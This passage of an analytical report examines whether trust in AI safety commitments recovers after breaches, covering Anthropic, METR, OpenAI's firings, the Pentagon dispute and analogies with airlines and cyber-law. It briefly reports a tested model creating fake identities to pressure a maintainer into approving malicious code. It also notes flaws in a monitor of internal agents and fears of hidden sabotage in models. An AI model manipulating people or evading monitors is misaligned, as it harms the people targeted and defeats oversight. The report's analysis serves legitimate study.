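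Reputation may have helped a little. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates name a safety practice because they want the job. Either way, the effect would give a lab more reason to keep its pledges, whatever other labs do. Altman and Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's September plan, and the accord then endorsed outside evaluators for the whole industry, so at least one practice has begun to spread.

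The explanation that danger has grown fits the coordination model quite well. When the cost and the peer effect are both 4, a pledge that every lab keeps survives even if its private benefit falls to zero. Once every lab has dropped it, a lab will resume it alone only if the private benefit reaches 4. Frightening incidents could raise the benefit that far, since a lab now has more to lose from a disaster of its own. The pledge would then return without any repair of trust, but it would need a much larger private benefit to return than it once needed to survive, as hysteresis predicts.

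However, the evidence fits a simpler explanation equally well, that labs become more careful as their models become more dangerous, regardless of their history. The original pressure has eased very little. The July signatories still described intense competition, and American companies still fear losing their lead to China. One LessWrong reader thought this fear had weakened because American labs had made it harder for Chinese companies to train models on their outputs, but this is only one outsider's impression. The 2026 steps therefore show only that some caution can return while the pressure continues, not what happens when it goes away.

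The second test is whether regaining trust required stronger conditions than before. Anthropic once offered only its word and now offers evaluators as well, which appears to meet this test. But more powerful models would justify closer inspection even if Anthropic had never withdrawn a promise.

The third test is whether Anthropic's past counted against it, and there is little sign that it did. Lifland and Häggström accept that the delay is real but object that it is too small, and they would presumably say the same to a lab with a spotless record. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and therefore an agreement with China, so a six-week delay by any lab would not have satisfied him. Karpf does worry that Anthropic will revise its proposals when they become inconvenient, but he thinks companies in general should not regulate themselves, and he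 finds Amodei more believable than Altman or Musk. Mowshowitz expressed the clearest distrust based on Anthropic's history, but he did so in April, before any of the new steps. No frontier lab with a clean record has made the same offer, so a direct comparison is impossible.

It is too early to tell whether the gap will last. The training delay came nine months after Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment, and it is not over. If Anthropic's security is still not good enough in January, the company will have to either extend the delay or abandon the standard it has just set for itself, with shareholders watching and rivals perhaps only a few months behind.

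## Do information-sharing arrangements recover after a breach of trust?

In January, outsiders will be able to tell whether Anthropic's security is good enough only if people inside the company share what they know. This kind of sharing breaks down easily because whoever shares takes the risk immediately, while most of the benefit comes later and goes to others.

Suppose hackers break into a company using a new method. If the company warns 20 others, the warning saves each of them $20,000, and the warnings they send in return are worth $20,000 to the company. But a customer might use the warning as evidence in a lawsuit that costs the company $5 million. If the chance of this is 1%, the expected cost is $50,000. The exchange is still worth $370,000 to the 21 companies together, but the company that warns the others loses $30,000 on average, so it keeps quiet. It will share only if it thinks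 the chance of such a lawsuit is below 0.4%. One well-known case could raise its estimate from 0.3% to 0.5% and end the sharing. A pilot who admits a mistake, or a researcher who tells an evaluator about a flaw, similarly risks their career.

### How airlines lost and regained their pilots' reports

An Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) invites airline staff to report their own mistakes in confidence. According to AeroSafety World's *Rebuilding ASAP* (2009), a committee, usually drawn from the airline, the union and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), reviews each report and plans a correction, such as extra training. The correction replaces FAA penalties and company discipline, unless the report appears to involve crime, drugs, alcohol or lies. American Airlines started the first programme in 1994, and by the end of 2008 more than 70 operators were running nearly 170.

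Even so, four of the programmes for pilots lapsed. Delta's ended in 2006, and those at American, Comair and US Airways ended in late 2008. In each case, the airline and its pilots' union disagreed about how fairly the airline treated people who filed reports. NBC DFW reported that American's union accused the company of using the programme to discipline captains for inadvertent lapses and wanted stronger job protection. Yet all the airlines and unions said they supported ASAP and wanted it back.

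The rules made it easy for a programme to collapse. Every two years, it expired unless the airline, the union and the FAA all agreed to continue it. If each of them independently agreed 95% of the time, a programme would have an 86% chance of surviving one renewal but only a 34% chance of surviving seven, or 14 years. If it had continued until all three wanted to end it, it would almost never have lapsed. William Voss, president of the Flight Safety Foundation, wanted to abolish the renewals. Rory Kay, safety chairman of the Air Line Pilots Association, was sceptical, arguing that the programmes depend on trust and that new people have to build it again.

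Delta announced on 28 January 2009 that its pilots would rejoin the Aviation Safety Action Program after more than two years. American's programme ended in October 2008, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Regrets American Airlines' Safety Program Demise* (2008), and was down for only five months. By February, American was asking its pilots' union to resume the programme, according to AP's *American Asks Pilots To Restart Safety Program* (2009), and the FAA was publicly urging American and US Airways to settle their disputes, according to ISHN's *Delta rejoins Aviation Safety Action Program* (2009). American's programme returned on 27 March, and Flight Safety Foundation's *FSF Praises Reinstatement of American Airlines ASAP* (2009) quotes Voss calling it "the last big program" to return.

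Delta had a working programme to copy after it merged with Northwest in October 2008, and its revised programme resembled Northwest's. At American, the distrust seems to have been limited to managers and pilots. In January 2009, while its pilots still had no programme, American started a new one for more than 18,000 flight attendants.

The return of these agreements counts against hysteresis. Delta's new terms resembled terms that already worked at another airline, so they are weak evidence that restoring a programme required more than maintaining one.

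It is less clear whether the pilots became as candid as before, since no published figures seem to compare the number of reports before and after the lapses. Such figures would be hard to interpret on their own. Suppose an airline's pilots make 1,000 mistakes a year and report 60% of them, so the airline gets 600 reports. If it gets only 400 after a lapse, the pilots may be reporting 40% of the same number of mistakes, or 60% of 667 mistakes, in which case flying has become safer. Many airlines can tell the difference because they also analyse data that aircraft record automatically. If the recorders show 300 badly flown approaches in each period, and pilots reported 180 of them before the lapse but only 120 after it, the share they report has fallen from 60% to 40%.

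Courts can also discourage reporting. In 2006, a Comair jet crashed while taking off from the wrong runway in Kentucky, killing 49 people. A federal judge later upheld an order to release the airline's ASAP reports because Congress could have protected them but never had. The Flight Safety Foundation and others estimated that about 98% of voluntarily disclosed safety information would disappear if its sources faced prosecution and penalties. The foundation was campaigning for legal protection at the time, so the figure may be too high. In 2012, Congress exempted such reports from freedom-of-information requests.

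### A sharing law that keeps expiring

Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to remove much of the risk in the lawsuit example. Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015's Lapse?* explains that the act shields companies from civil liability when they share signs of an attack with one another or with the government. The act also lets competitors exchange warnings without breaking competition law or giving up the confidentiality of their lawyers' advice.

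The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 expired on 30 September 2025. Congress revived it on 12 November, but only until 30 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). It lapsed again for a few days before President Trump signed a renewal on 3 February, which ran until the end of September and applied retroactively from the first expiry (*Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*). In September, the House of Representatives approved another extension, to 11 December 2026 (Alger, 2026, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended*).

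The lapse of CISA 2015 is a fairly clean test of whether a temporary interruption does lasting damage. The law lapsed because Congress failed to renew it in time, without any company breaking a promise, and the November extension restored its provisions unchanged. Even so, in *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine advised companies to prepare for another lapse and review how they shared information. It added that the run of short renewals and lapses made it hard for companies to know whether they could rely on the law. Retroactive protection also gives little reassurance to a company that has to decide in October whether to send a warning, because it can't know what Congress will do in February.

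Companies may therefore rely less on the law than they did before it lapsed, even though its text is the same, which is one of the signs of hysteresis. But their caution may be due less to the past lapse than to the next expiry date, which is a present condition. A ten-year renewal, which the White House wanted and some members of Congress resisted, would help separate the two explanations. If companies still held back several years into it, the past lapse would be the more likely cause.

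Legal protection also does not guarantee that anyone shares. In 2024, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security reported that the number of threat indicators passing through the government's automated sharing system had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022, even though the law was in force throughout. The inspector general attributed the fall partly to one important federal agency having stopped contributing.

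### Agreements with governments and between labs

The labs' sharing with governments also began with a promise they did not fully keep. At the Bletchley Park AI summit in November 2023, leading companies agreed to let governments test new models before release. Politico reported the following April that most of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. The two institutes then jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

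Both governments soon changed the purpose of their institutes. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In June, the US Commerce Department turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which focuses on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The testing continued, and in September Anthropic and OpenAI both described their work with the two institutes. OpenAI said the American centre had found two security flaws in its ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI fixed within one business day.

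Awkward results still reach the public. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) also notes Anthropic's disclosure that its model Claude Mythos 5, in a test by the British institute, created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute said it had found no evidence of real-world harm.

The agreements therefore outlasted a change of president and purpose. This is weak evidence of recovery, because neither side had broken them. They also suit both parties, since the labs get expert testing and governments learn about threats to national security. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026 strained relations much more, yet in December Anthropic and OpenAI still told the government about weaknesses in widely used cryptography before announcing them.

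Labs also share information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and that Amazon and Meta joined a year later. In March 2025, the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Outsiders know very little about what the members exchange, so the public might never find out if one of them stopped contributing after a quarrel.

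The forum's members compete directly, so they have more reason for caution than most companies that share information about cyber threats. The 2015 law would probably protect a lab that warned rivals about hackers trying to steal model weights. Safety teams would also badly want to know if a rival's model lies about its work, but the law is much less likely to protect the lab that tells them, because this is not obviously a cyber threat.

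### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR's assessment of Anthropic shows that a company can share much more with an evaluator than with the public. According to Bot Mutiny, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from 12 August. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models for the work.

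METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to redact any non-public information, redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to reveal that it had relied on redacted evidence. The report includes a table describing what METR had seen but could not discuss, such as estimates of algorithmic progress. Readers know roughly what is missing, but they have to rely on METR's account of what the missing evidence shows.

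Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect information that could speed up other developers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) had already explained that some of its information could help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive, and that it gave evaluators deep access as an alternative to publishing everything. This reasoning is plausible, but Anthropic also profits from keeping information from rivals, so outsiders can't tell how many of the redactions were made for safety reasons.

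A heavily redacted report can reflect more openness than an unredacted one. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR earlier in the autumn, assessed another part of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but redacted nothing. However, the reviewers had seen only the internal version of the report. By November, METR had seen much more, so Anthropic had more to protect.

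Anthropic had also planned to let METR check how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but dropped this partway through the work, before METR had reached any conclusion. A similar outside check at OpenAI could have settled the argument over whether the company ever gave its superalignment team the promised fifth of its computing power.

Evaluators take risks as well. METR acknowledges that it could lose future access to companies because it is willing to criticise redactions. One member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, which is close to the danger Karpf described. METR disclosed this and had that person's work reviewed by a colleague without the conflict.

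Access let METR compare what Anthropic had told the public with what it believed internally. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in August, the public version of Anthropic's risk report described the speed-up from AI as substantial but less than twofold. The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure was more likely to be lower, though a factor above 2 was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its leading indicators.

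The public statement was therefore accurate but sounded more certain than the company was. This mattered because, under Anthropic's policy, a model starts to count as "highly capable" at roughly a doubling of the pace of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

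### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which the company had asked to examine the incident. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager on the safety team, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

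OpenAI says that all three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and it told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company says that each of them broke the policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that OpenAI denies the dismissals "were about safety concerns or speaking out". A research leader told staff in a memo that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns. OpenAI has not published the details of the alleged violations.

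In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, the researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni argue that they acted within their jobs and the norms of the time, and that the company was writing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation as it went along. They deny leaking a story about models that would be harder to monitor. According to the letter, Balesni removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Wang had been given access to an executive's email for recruiting and asked for it to be removed when she no longer needed it. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes. Korbak says OpenAI told him only that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and gave him nothing in writing.

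Outsiders cannot determine which account is correct, because most of the evidence is in OpenAI's files. The two accounts may also be partly compatible. A researcher could break a new confidentiality rule in good faith, and the company could dismiss that researcher purely for breaking it. Colleagues who did not know what the rule allowed would still have reason to stop talking to evaluators, so the dismissals could discourage sharing even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct.

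Korbak and colleagues say this has already happened and that their former coworkers are now afraid to speak. Their claim is hard to check because the three have an obvious grievance, and employees who really were afraid would be the least likely to confirm it in public. Another open letter might provide a rough test. In July, 394 OpenAI employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*. If far fewer signed a similar statement now, that would support the claim, although some employees might also have changed their minds.

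The dispute resembles the one at American Airlines, where pilots also believed that the company was punishing people for sharing information. But the pilots had a union and a regulator involved, and a written list of the offences that ASAP did not protect. California's SB 53 protects safety staff who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities or to certain people inside the company, but it does not cover reports to private evaluators such as METR. The researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside organisations, which would at least give employees written rules.

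Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* that twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI to protect whistleblowers and to keep its model pause in place until independent oversight existed. Nolan (2026) argues in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that, for now, the labs alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. SB 53 has begun to limit that freedom by requiring large developers to report critical incidents to the state, but the state does not have to publish the reports.

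The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to give evaluators much less access. OpenAI has not ended its work with METR. On 16 November, its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. The fear about access has some support. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman had promised in September. The dismissals may not have caused these restrictions, since a first trial might be narrow for ordinary security reasons.

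Six people from Apollo Research will work inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says OpenAI has agreed that they can publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work. This is one useful protection for evaluators, because they can tell the public if OpenAI narrows their access.

### Signed agreements and withheld information

An arrangement can look healthy from outside while the people in it have stopped telling each other anything important.

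| Arrangement | What outsiders can see | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Airline reporting | When programmes lapsed and returned | Mistakes that pilots did not report |
| Cyber-threat sharing | When the legal protection was in force | Warnings that companies chose not to send |
| Government testing of AI models | Agreements and some results | Findings that labs or governments held back |
| Frontier Model Forum | Its members and their 2025 agreement | Nearly everything the members tell one another |
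| METR at Anthropic | METR's conclusions and a list of redacted topics | The redacted evidence, and anything METR did not see |
| OpenAI's evaluators | The four partners and the rules of the pilot | What employees no longer tell them |

The visible parts of the arrangements have mostly returned within months or never stopped, so these cases give little support to the idea that information-sharing agreements are hard to restore. They are much weaker evidence about candour, because a lab that reports 10 incidents in a year may have had 10 or 100, and a rise in reports after a scandal could mean more accidents or more honesty.

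Embedded evaluators could tell these apart, as airlines can with flight recorders, by drawing a random sample of incidents from a lab's internal logs and counting how many the lab had reported. If the lab had reported 30 of 50 sampled incidents, the estimated share would be 60%, give or take about 14 percentage points. Repeating this before and after a dispute would show whether candour fell and whether it recovered, provided that the logs are complete. OpenAI's logs may have been incomplete. Bot Mutiny notes that METR and Redwood Research found vulnerabilities in the system that was monitoring the company's internal AI agents in July, so some incidents may never have been logged.

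## Has trust between AI labs and the US government recovered from open conflict?

In 2026, Anthropic fought the US government in two courts while continuing to share sensitive information with it. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. On 5 December, the White House promoted a statement by Anthropic and OpenAI about weaknesses they had first reported to the government. The recovery looks quick but incomplete, because the Pentagon still excludes Anthropic's models from its systems and Anthropic is still asking the courts to end the exclusion.

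### An executive order that did not last

The labs already had reason to treat federal AI policy as temporary. In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the largest new models to report their training plans and safety tests to the government. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives presidents power over industries important to national security. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

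The revocation hardly betrayed the labs, since it freed them from a duty and Trump had campaigned on it. It probably still lowered their expectations of federal rules. The turn in American politics was one of Anthropic's reasons for dropping its pause commitment a year later. But the revocation was only one of several signs of that turn, and nobody can isolate its effect.

A better test would come if a later president reissued the order. Labs would know it might last only until the next election, and might spend less on complying than they did in 2023. Iran's negotiators similarly trusted a president's word less after Trump left the nuclear deal.

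### Two uses that Anthropic would not allow

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) states that the Pentagon cleared Anthropic to support top-secret projects after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Throughout, Anthropic's terms barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic could not technically enforce these limits or see what the Pentagon did with the model.

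In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". In January, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put such a clause into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for the first, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI would make possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

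The government's basic objection was that a private company should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supports the Pentagon's position, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that commanders face uncertainty when the maker of a critical AI system reserves control over its lawful uses.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk, and so a danger to national security, or treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions.

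Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, Trump announced the federal ban, and Hegseth said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Anthropic was formally designated a supply-chain risk on 3 March. The law that Hegseth first invoked defines such a risk as the possibility that an adversary might sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Pentagon's original instructions for applying that law referred to foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements".

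### Two courts disagree

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two places. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against them on 27 August. She found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism, had given the company no chance to respond beforehand, and had misapplied the law on supply-chain risks. The ruling still allowed the Pentagon to choose another supplier.

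The second case concerned a 2018 law on federal purchasing security. In April, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a limited financial risk to one company against interference in how the Pentagon obtained vital technology during a war. On 25 September, the court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national security tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

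Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects it to rehear this case.

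Both results stand for now, so civilian agencies may buy from Anthropic, while the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it. The Pentagon has shown no sign of softening its position. Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling* quotes Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, insisting that the designation still applied.

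### Distrust or punishment?

In the government's case, the district court found "only one factor unique to Anthropic on which Defendants rely: 'trust.'" In the four-page memo that justified the designation, Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The government stopped pressing this point after Anthropic showed that it cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque.

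The remaining fear was that Anthropic might hide something in a future version before delivering it. The Pentagon tests each model first, but tests cannot fully rule out behaviour that appears only in rare situations. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box". An honest supplier would struggle to disprove that suspicion, as in Levine's reputation trap.

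Lin thought the suspicion was a pretext. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here." Officials who feared sabotage were unlikely to be close to signing a contract. Lin considered it plausible that the government would have quietly made a deal with Anthropic after publicly punishing it.

The prospects for recovery depend partly on which account is right. A government that is punishing a company can stop whenever it has made its point, like players in repeated games who defect once or twice and then cooperate again. If officials sincerely believe that Anthropic might sabotage its models, they need evidence that it won't, which a contract can't provide. Each account may also be true of different officials. Michael was still negotiating while Hegseth and Trump were announcing penalties, and one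 official's anger need not reflect another's assessment of the risk.

### Each side had relied on the other

Anthropic had reason to think its two restrictions were acceptable, because the Pentagon had worked under them for about two years and praised the results. The government then used them as grounds for a ban without giving the company a formal chance to answer. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about being associated with it, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the measures, if fully enforced, could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

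The Pentagon had relied on Anthropic too. It had put Claude into systems it was using during a war, then found that the company would not accept its standard terms. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's role in a military operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use, and Lin found no evidence that anyone at Anthropic had tried to stop it. Still, a commander who hears such a question could reasonably wonder what the company would do in a later operation.

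The dispute also worried other suppliers. Trade associations told the court that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or hearing, and 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the measures would discourage open debate about the technology's dangers. The appeals ruling revived the worry. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the technology trade association CCIA, argues that the ruling increases uncertainty for contractors generally. In Schmidt's study, when a state left a treaty, only fellow members cooperated less with it. Here, companies outside the dispute had reason to reconsider how far they could rely on the government, although nobody has yet shown that they sold it less.

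### Cooperation without much trust

Conflict and cooperation went on side by side throughout the year.

| Time in 2026 | Conflict | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Early March | Hegseth designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk | Michael tells Amodei that a contract is close |
| April | The appeals court leaves the Pentagon's exclusion in force | White House officials and Amodei discuss using Anthropic's new model, Mythos |
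| June to August | The White House shuts down Anthropic's leading models, and Lin rules against the government | Talks on Mythos continue |
| Late September | The appeals court upholds the exclusion | Amodei and Trump sign the White House Accord four days later |
| October to December | Anthropic asks for a rehearing | Anthropic and OpenAI consult officials about weaknesses in encryption |

Mythos was the first reason for renewed contact. Anthropic briefed senior officials on the model before making it available outside the company, and announced on 7 April that it would use the model for defensive cybersecurity. The US District Court for the Northern District of California cites news reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA began deploying it around that time. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so part of the department was reportedly adopting an Anthropic model within weeks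 of the department deciding to remove the company's models. The government did not explain this to the court.

The June shutdown interrupted this recovery. In *Anthropic's AI safety paradox*, Stan (2026) recounts that Anthropic at first withheld its most powerful model from the public and later released it, and that the White House then shut down the company's flagship models. The shutdown did not become permanent, and by the end of November Anthropic was voluntarily pausing new launches. If the White House had required new safeguards before letting the models return, that would be some evidence of a higher return threshold, though the models' dangers might have justified the same safeguards for any lab.

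Cooperation requires only that both sides expect to gain, so it can happen with very little trust. Let G be what officials gain from a deal, p the chance they see of the other side letting them down, and L what they would then lose. Leaving aside safeguards, the deal is worth making if

G > p · L

With the same level of trust in Anthropic, officials might listen to its warnings about security flaws but refuse to use Claude in a weapons system. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that Anthropic would let them down. If a warning is worth 10 to them and a misleading one would do 20 in harm, the expected harm is 4, so they listen. If using Claude in a weapons system is also worth 10 but hidden sabotage would do 100 in harm, the expected harm is 20, so they refuse.

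Safeguards can make the second deal worthwhile. If extra testing costs 3 and reduces the possible loss from 100 to 30, officials gain 10, pay 3 and expect to lose 6, for a net gain of 1. They would use Claude with the extra tests whenever p was between about 4% and 23%. Dropping the tests would save them money only if p was below about 4%. Cooperation can therefore resume long before trust does, and a party giving up a safeguard it could have kept is a better sign of trust than renewed cooperation.

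By that measure, neither side had recovered much by December. The Pentagon kept its exclusion in place. Anthropic asked Lin for a permanent injunction even though the government had stopped enforcing its measures, and Lin agreed that this did not guarantee the government wouldn't repeat them. The government was still defending the measures and had declined to accept a binding order against repeating them.

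### The weaknesses reported in December

The cryptography disclosure is the strongest evidence of some trust. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when (Anthropic, 2026). They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They also promised to strengthen the safeguards that stop their models from helping people develop such attacks.

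Each side could have gained by letting the other down. The labs could have won attention by publishing a spectacular result first. The NSA spies on foreign communications as well as protecting American ones, so it might have preferred to exploit the encryption weaknesses. Instead, on 2 December it called for an immediate speed-up of the move to newer encryption, and eight technology companies backed the call, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026).

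But both sides had strong reasons to cooperate. The labs depend on the same encryption as everyone else and would have shared the blame for an attack. Officials needed the labs because the labs had made the discovery. The first days of public warnings had also gone badly, with mixed messages and a plunge in the price of Bitcoin, so a coordinated statement suited both sides. Caputo and colleagues quote Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, calling such cooperation "essential" and reminding the companies of their promises in the White House Accord. Clayton's appeal to a voluntary promise suggests officials think the accord has some force, or at least that mentioning it is useful.

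The disclosure also brought together Anthropic and OpenAI, which had been on bad terms. In an internal memo in February, Amodei had called much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon were saying about their new agreement "straight up lies". Nine months later, the two labs were speaking jointly. As with the government, a shared problem was enough for them to cooperate, regardless of what they thought of each other.

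### How the Pentagon treated OpenAI and Google

JURIST's *Anthropic sues US Defense Department over 'supply chain risk' designation* reports that OpenAI struck a new deal to supply the Pentagon after Anthropic's talks failed. This suggests that Anthropic lost business because of the conflict, but it does not separate the effect of past conflict from that of the current disagreement. Anthropic was still refusing the two uses, while OpenAI had reached terms that the Pentagon accepted, so a buyer would have preferred OpenAI even if it ignored the past.

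The two companies had more equal access to the rest of the government. Both signed the accord and advised officials on the encryption weaknesses. Anthropic's past therefore seems to matter mainly in one department, where the original disagreement continues.

In 2018, the year of its weapons pledge, Google decided not to renew its contract for the Pentagon's drone-footage project. In December 2022, while the pledge was still in place, the Pentagon chose Google as one of four suppliers for a large cloud-computing contract. In July 2025, it offered Google and Anthropic the same kind of AI agreement, each worth up to $200 million. A lab can evidently refuse military work and be back in favour within about four years. But Google's dispute was milder than Anthropic's, because Google left a project at the end of its contract and didn't limit what the Pentagon could do with a product already in use.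 No president called Google a danger to American lives.

### What the four tests can answer

The pressure that broke the relationship between Anthropic and the Pentagon has not eased. The Pentagon still wants unrestricted lawful use, Anthropic still refuses, and the same president and secretary are in office. Their failure to reconcile can be explained by this continuing disagreement, so it provides very little evidence about hysteresis either way. The pressure did ease between Anthropic and the civilian agencies when Judge Lin suspended the ban, and working contact resumed within weeks. That counts against hysteresis, though it took a court's intervention.

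On the second test, Anthropic's behavior is better evidence of a higher return threshold than the Pentagon's. Anthropic once worked with the government under ordinary contracts, but since the ban it has wanted a court order to protect it from another ban. The Pentagon also demands more than it did in 2024, when it accepted Claude with restrictions. But it raised its demands before the break and applied them to every supplier, so they helped cause the conflict and cannot be evidence of a higher return threshold.

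The evidence on the third test is contradictory. If history is the only obstacle, the Pentagon would reject Anthropic even if the company accepted the disputed clause. Government lawyers came close to saying this when they argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever its contract allowed. Lin concluded that accepting the clause would not have saved the company. But Michael's email suggests that agreeing on wording would have been enough, at least on 4 March. Anthropic could settle the question by accepting the clause, but it has good reasons not to.

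Nine months is too short for the fourth test, and the appeal is still pending. A fairer comparison will be possible if the full appeals court strikes down the exclusion or a new secretary lifts it. The Pentagon might then buy Claude under the same contract and testing requirements as OpenAI's models. If it still asked Anthropic for extra safeguards years later, with no remaining dispute over permitted uses, the 2026 conflict would be the most likely reason.

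## What makes a commitment easier to rebuild or safer to revise?

Extra safeguards, like those the Pentagon might demand from Anthropic, can help two parties work together before they trust each other. They help only if they address whatever is preventing the commitment from being restored. For example, an audit will not persuade a lab to recommit if it is waiting for its rivals to go first, and a joint pledge does little for a lab whose conduct nobody can observe.

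### Letting outsiders check

A lab can behave well for years without regaining trust if nobody can see what it does. Suppose a lab breaks a hard promise, and an observer then thinks there is a 25% chance that the lab is committed. The lab makes a new hard promise and later reports keeping it. An opportunist that had broken the new promise would report the same thing, so the observer's estimate stays at 25%.

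An observer who cannot see whether a lab kept its promise might rely on an auditor who passes every lab that did and catches four out of five that did not. Committed labs, which keep hard promises 90% of the time, would pass 92% of these audits. Opportunists, which keep them 30% of the time, would pass 44%. The observer's belief that a lab is committed would therefore rise to 41% after a pass, compared with 50% if the observer could see directly that the lab kept its promise. If the auditor caught only one in five broken promises, it would rise to just 28%.

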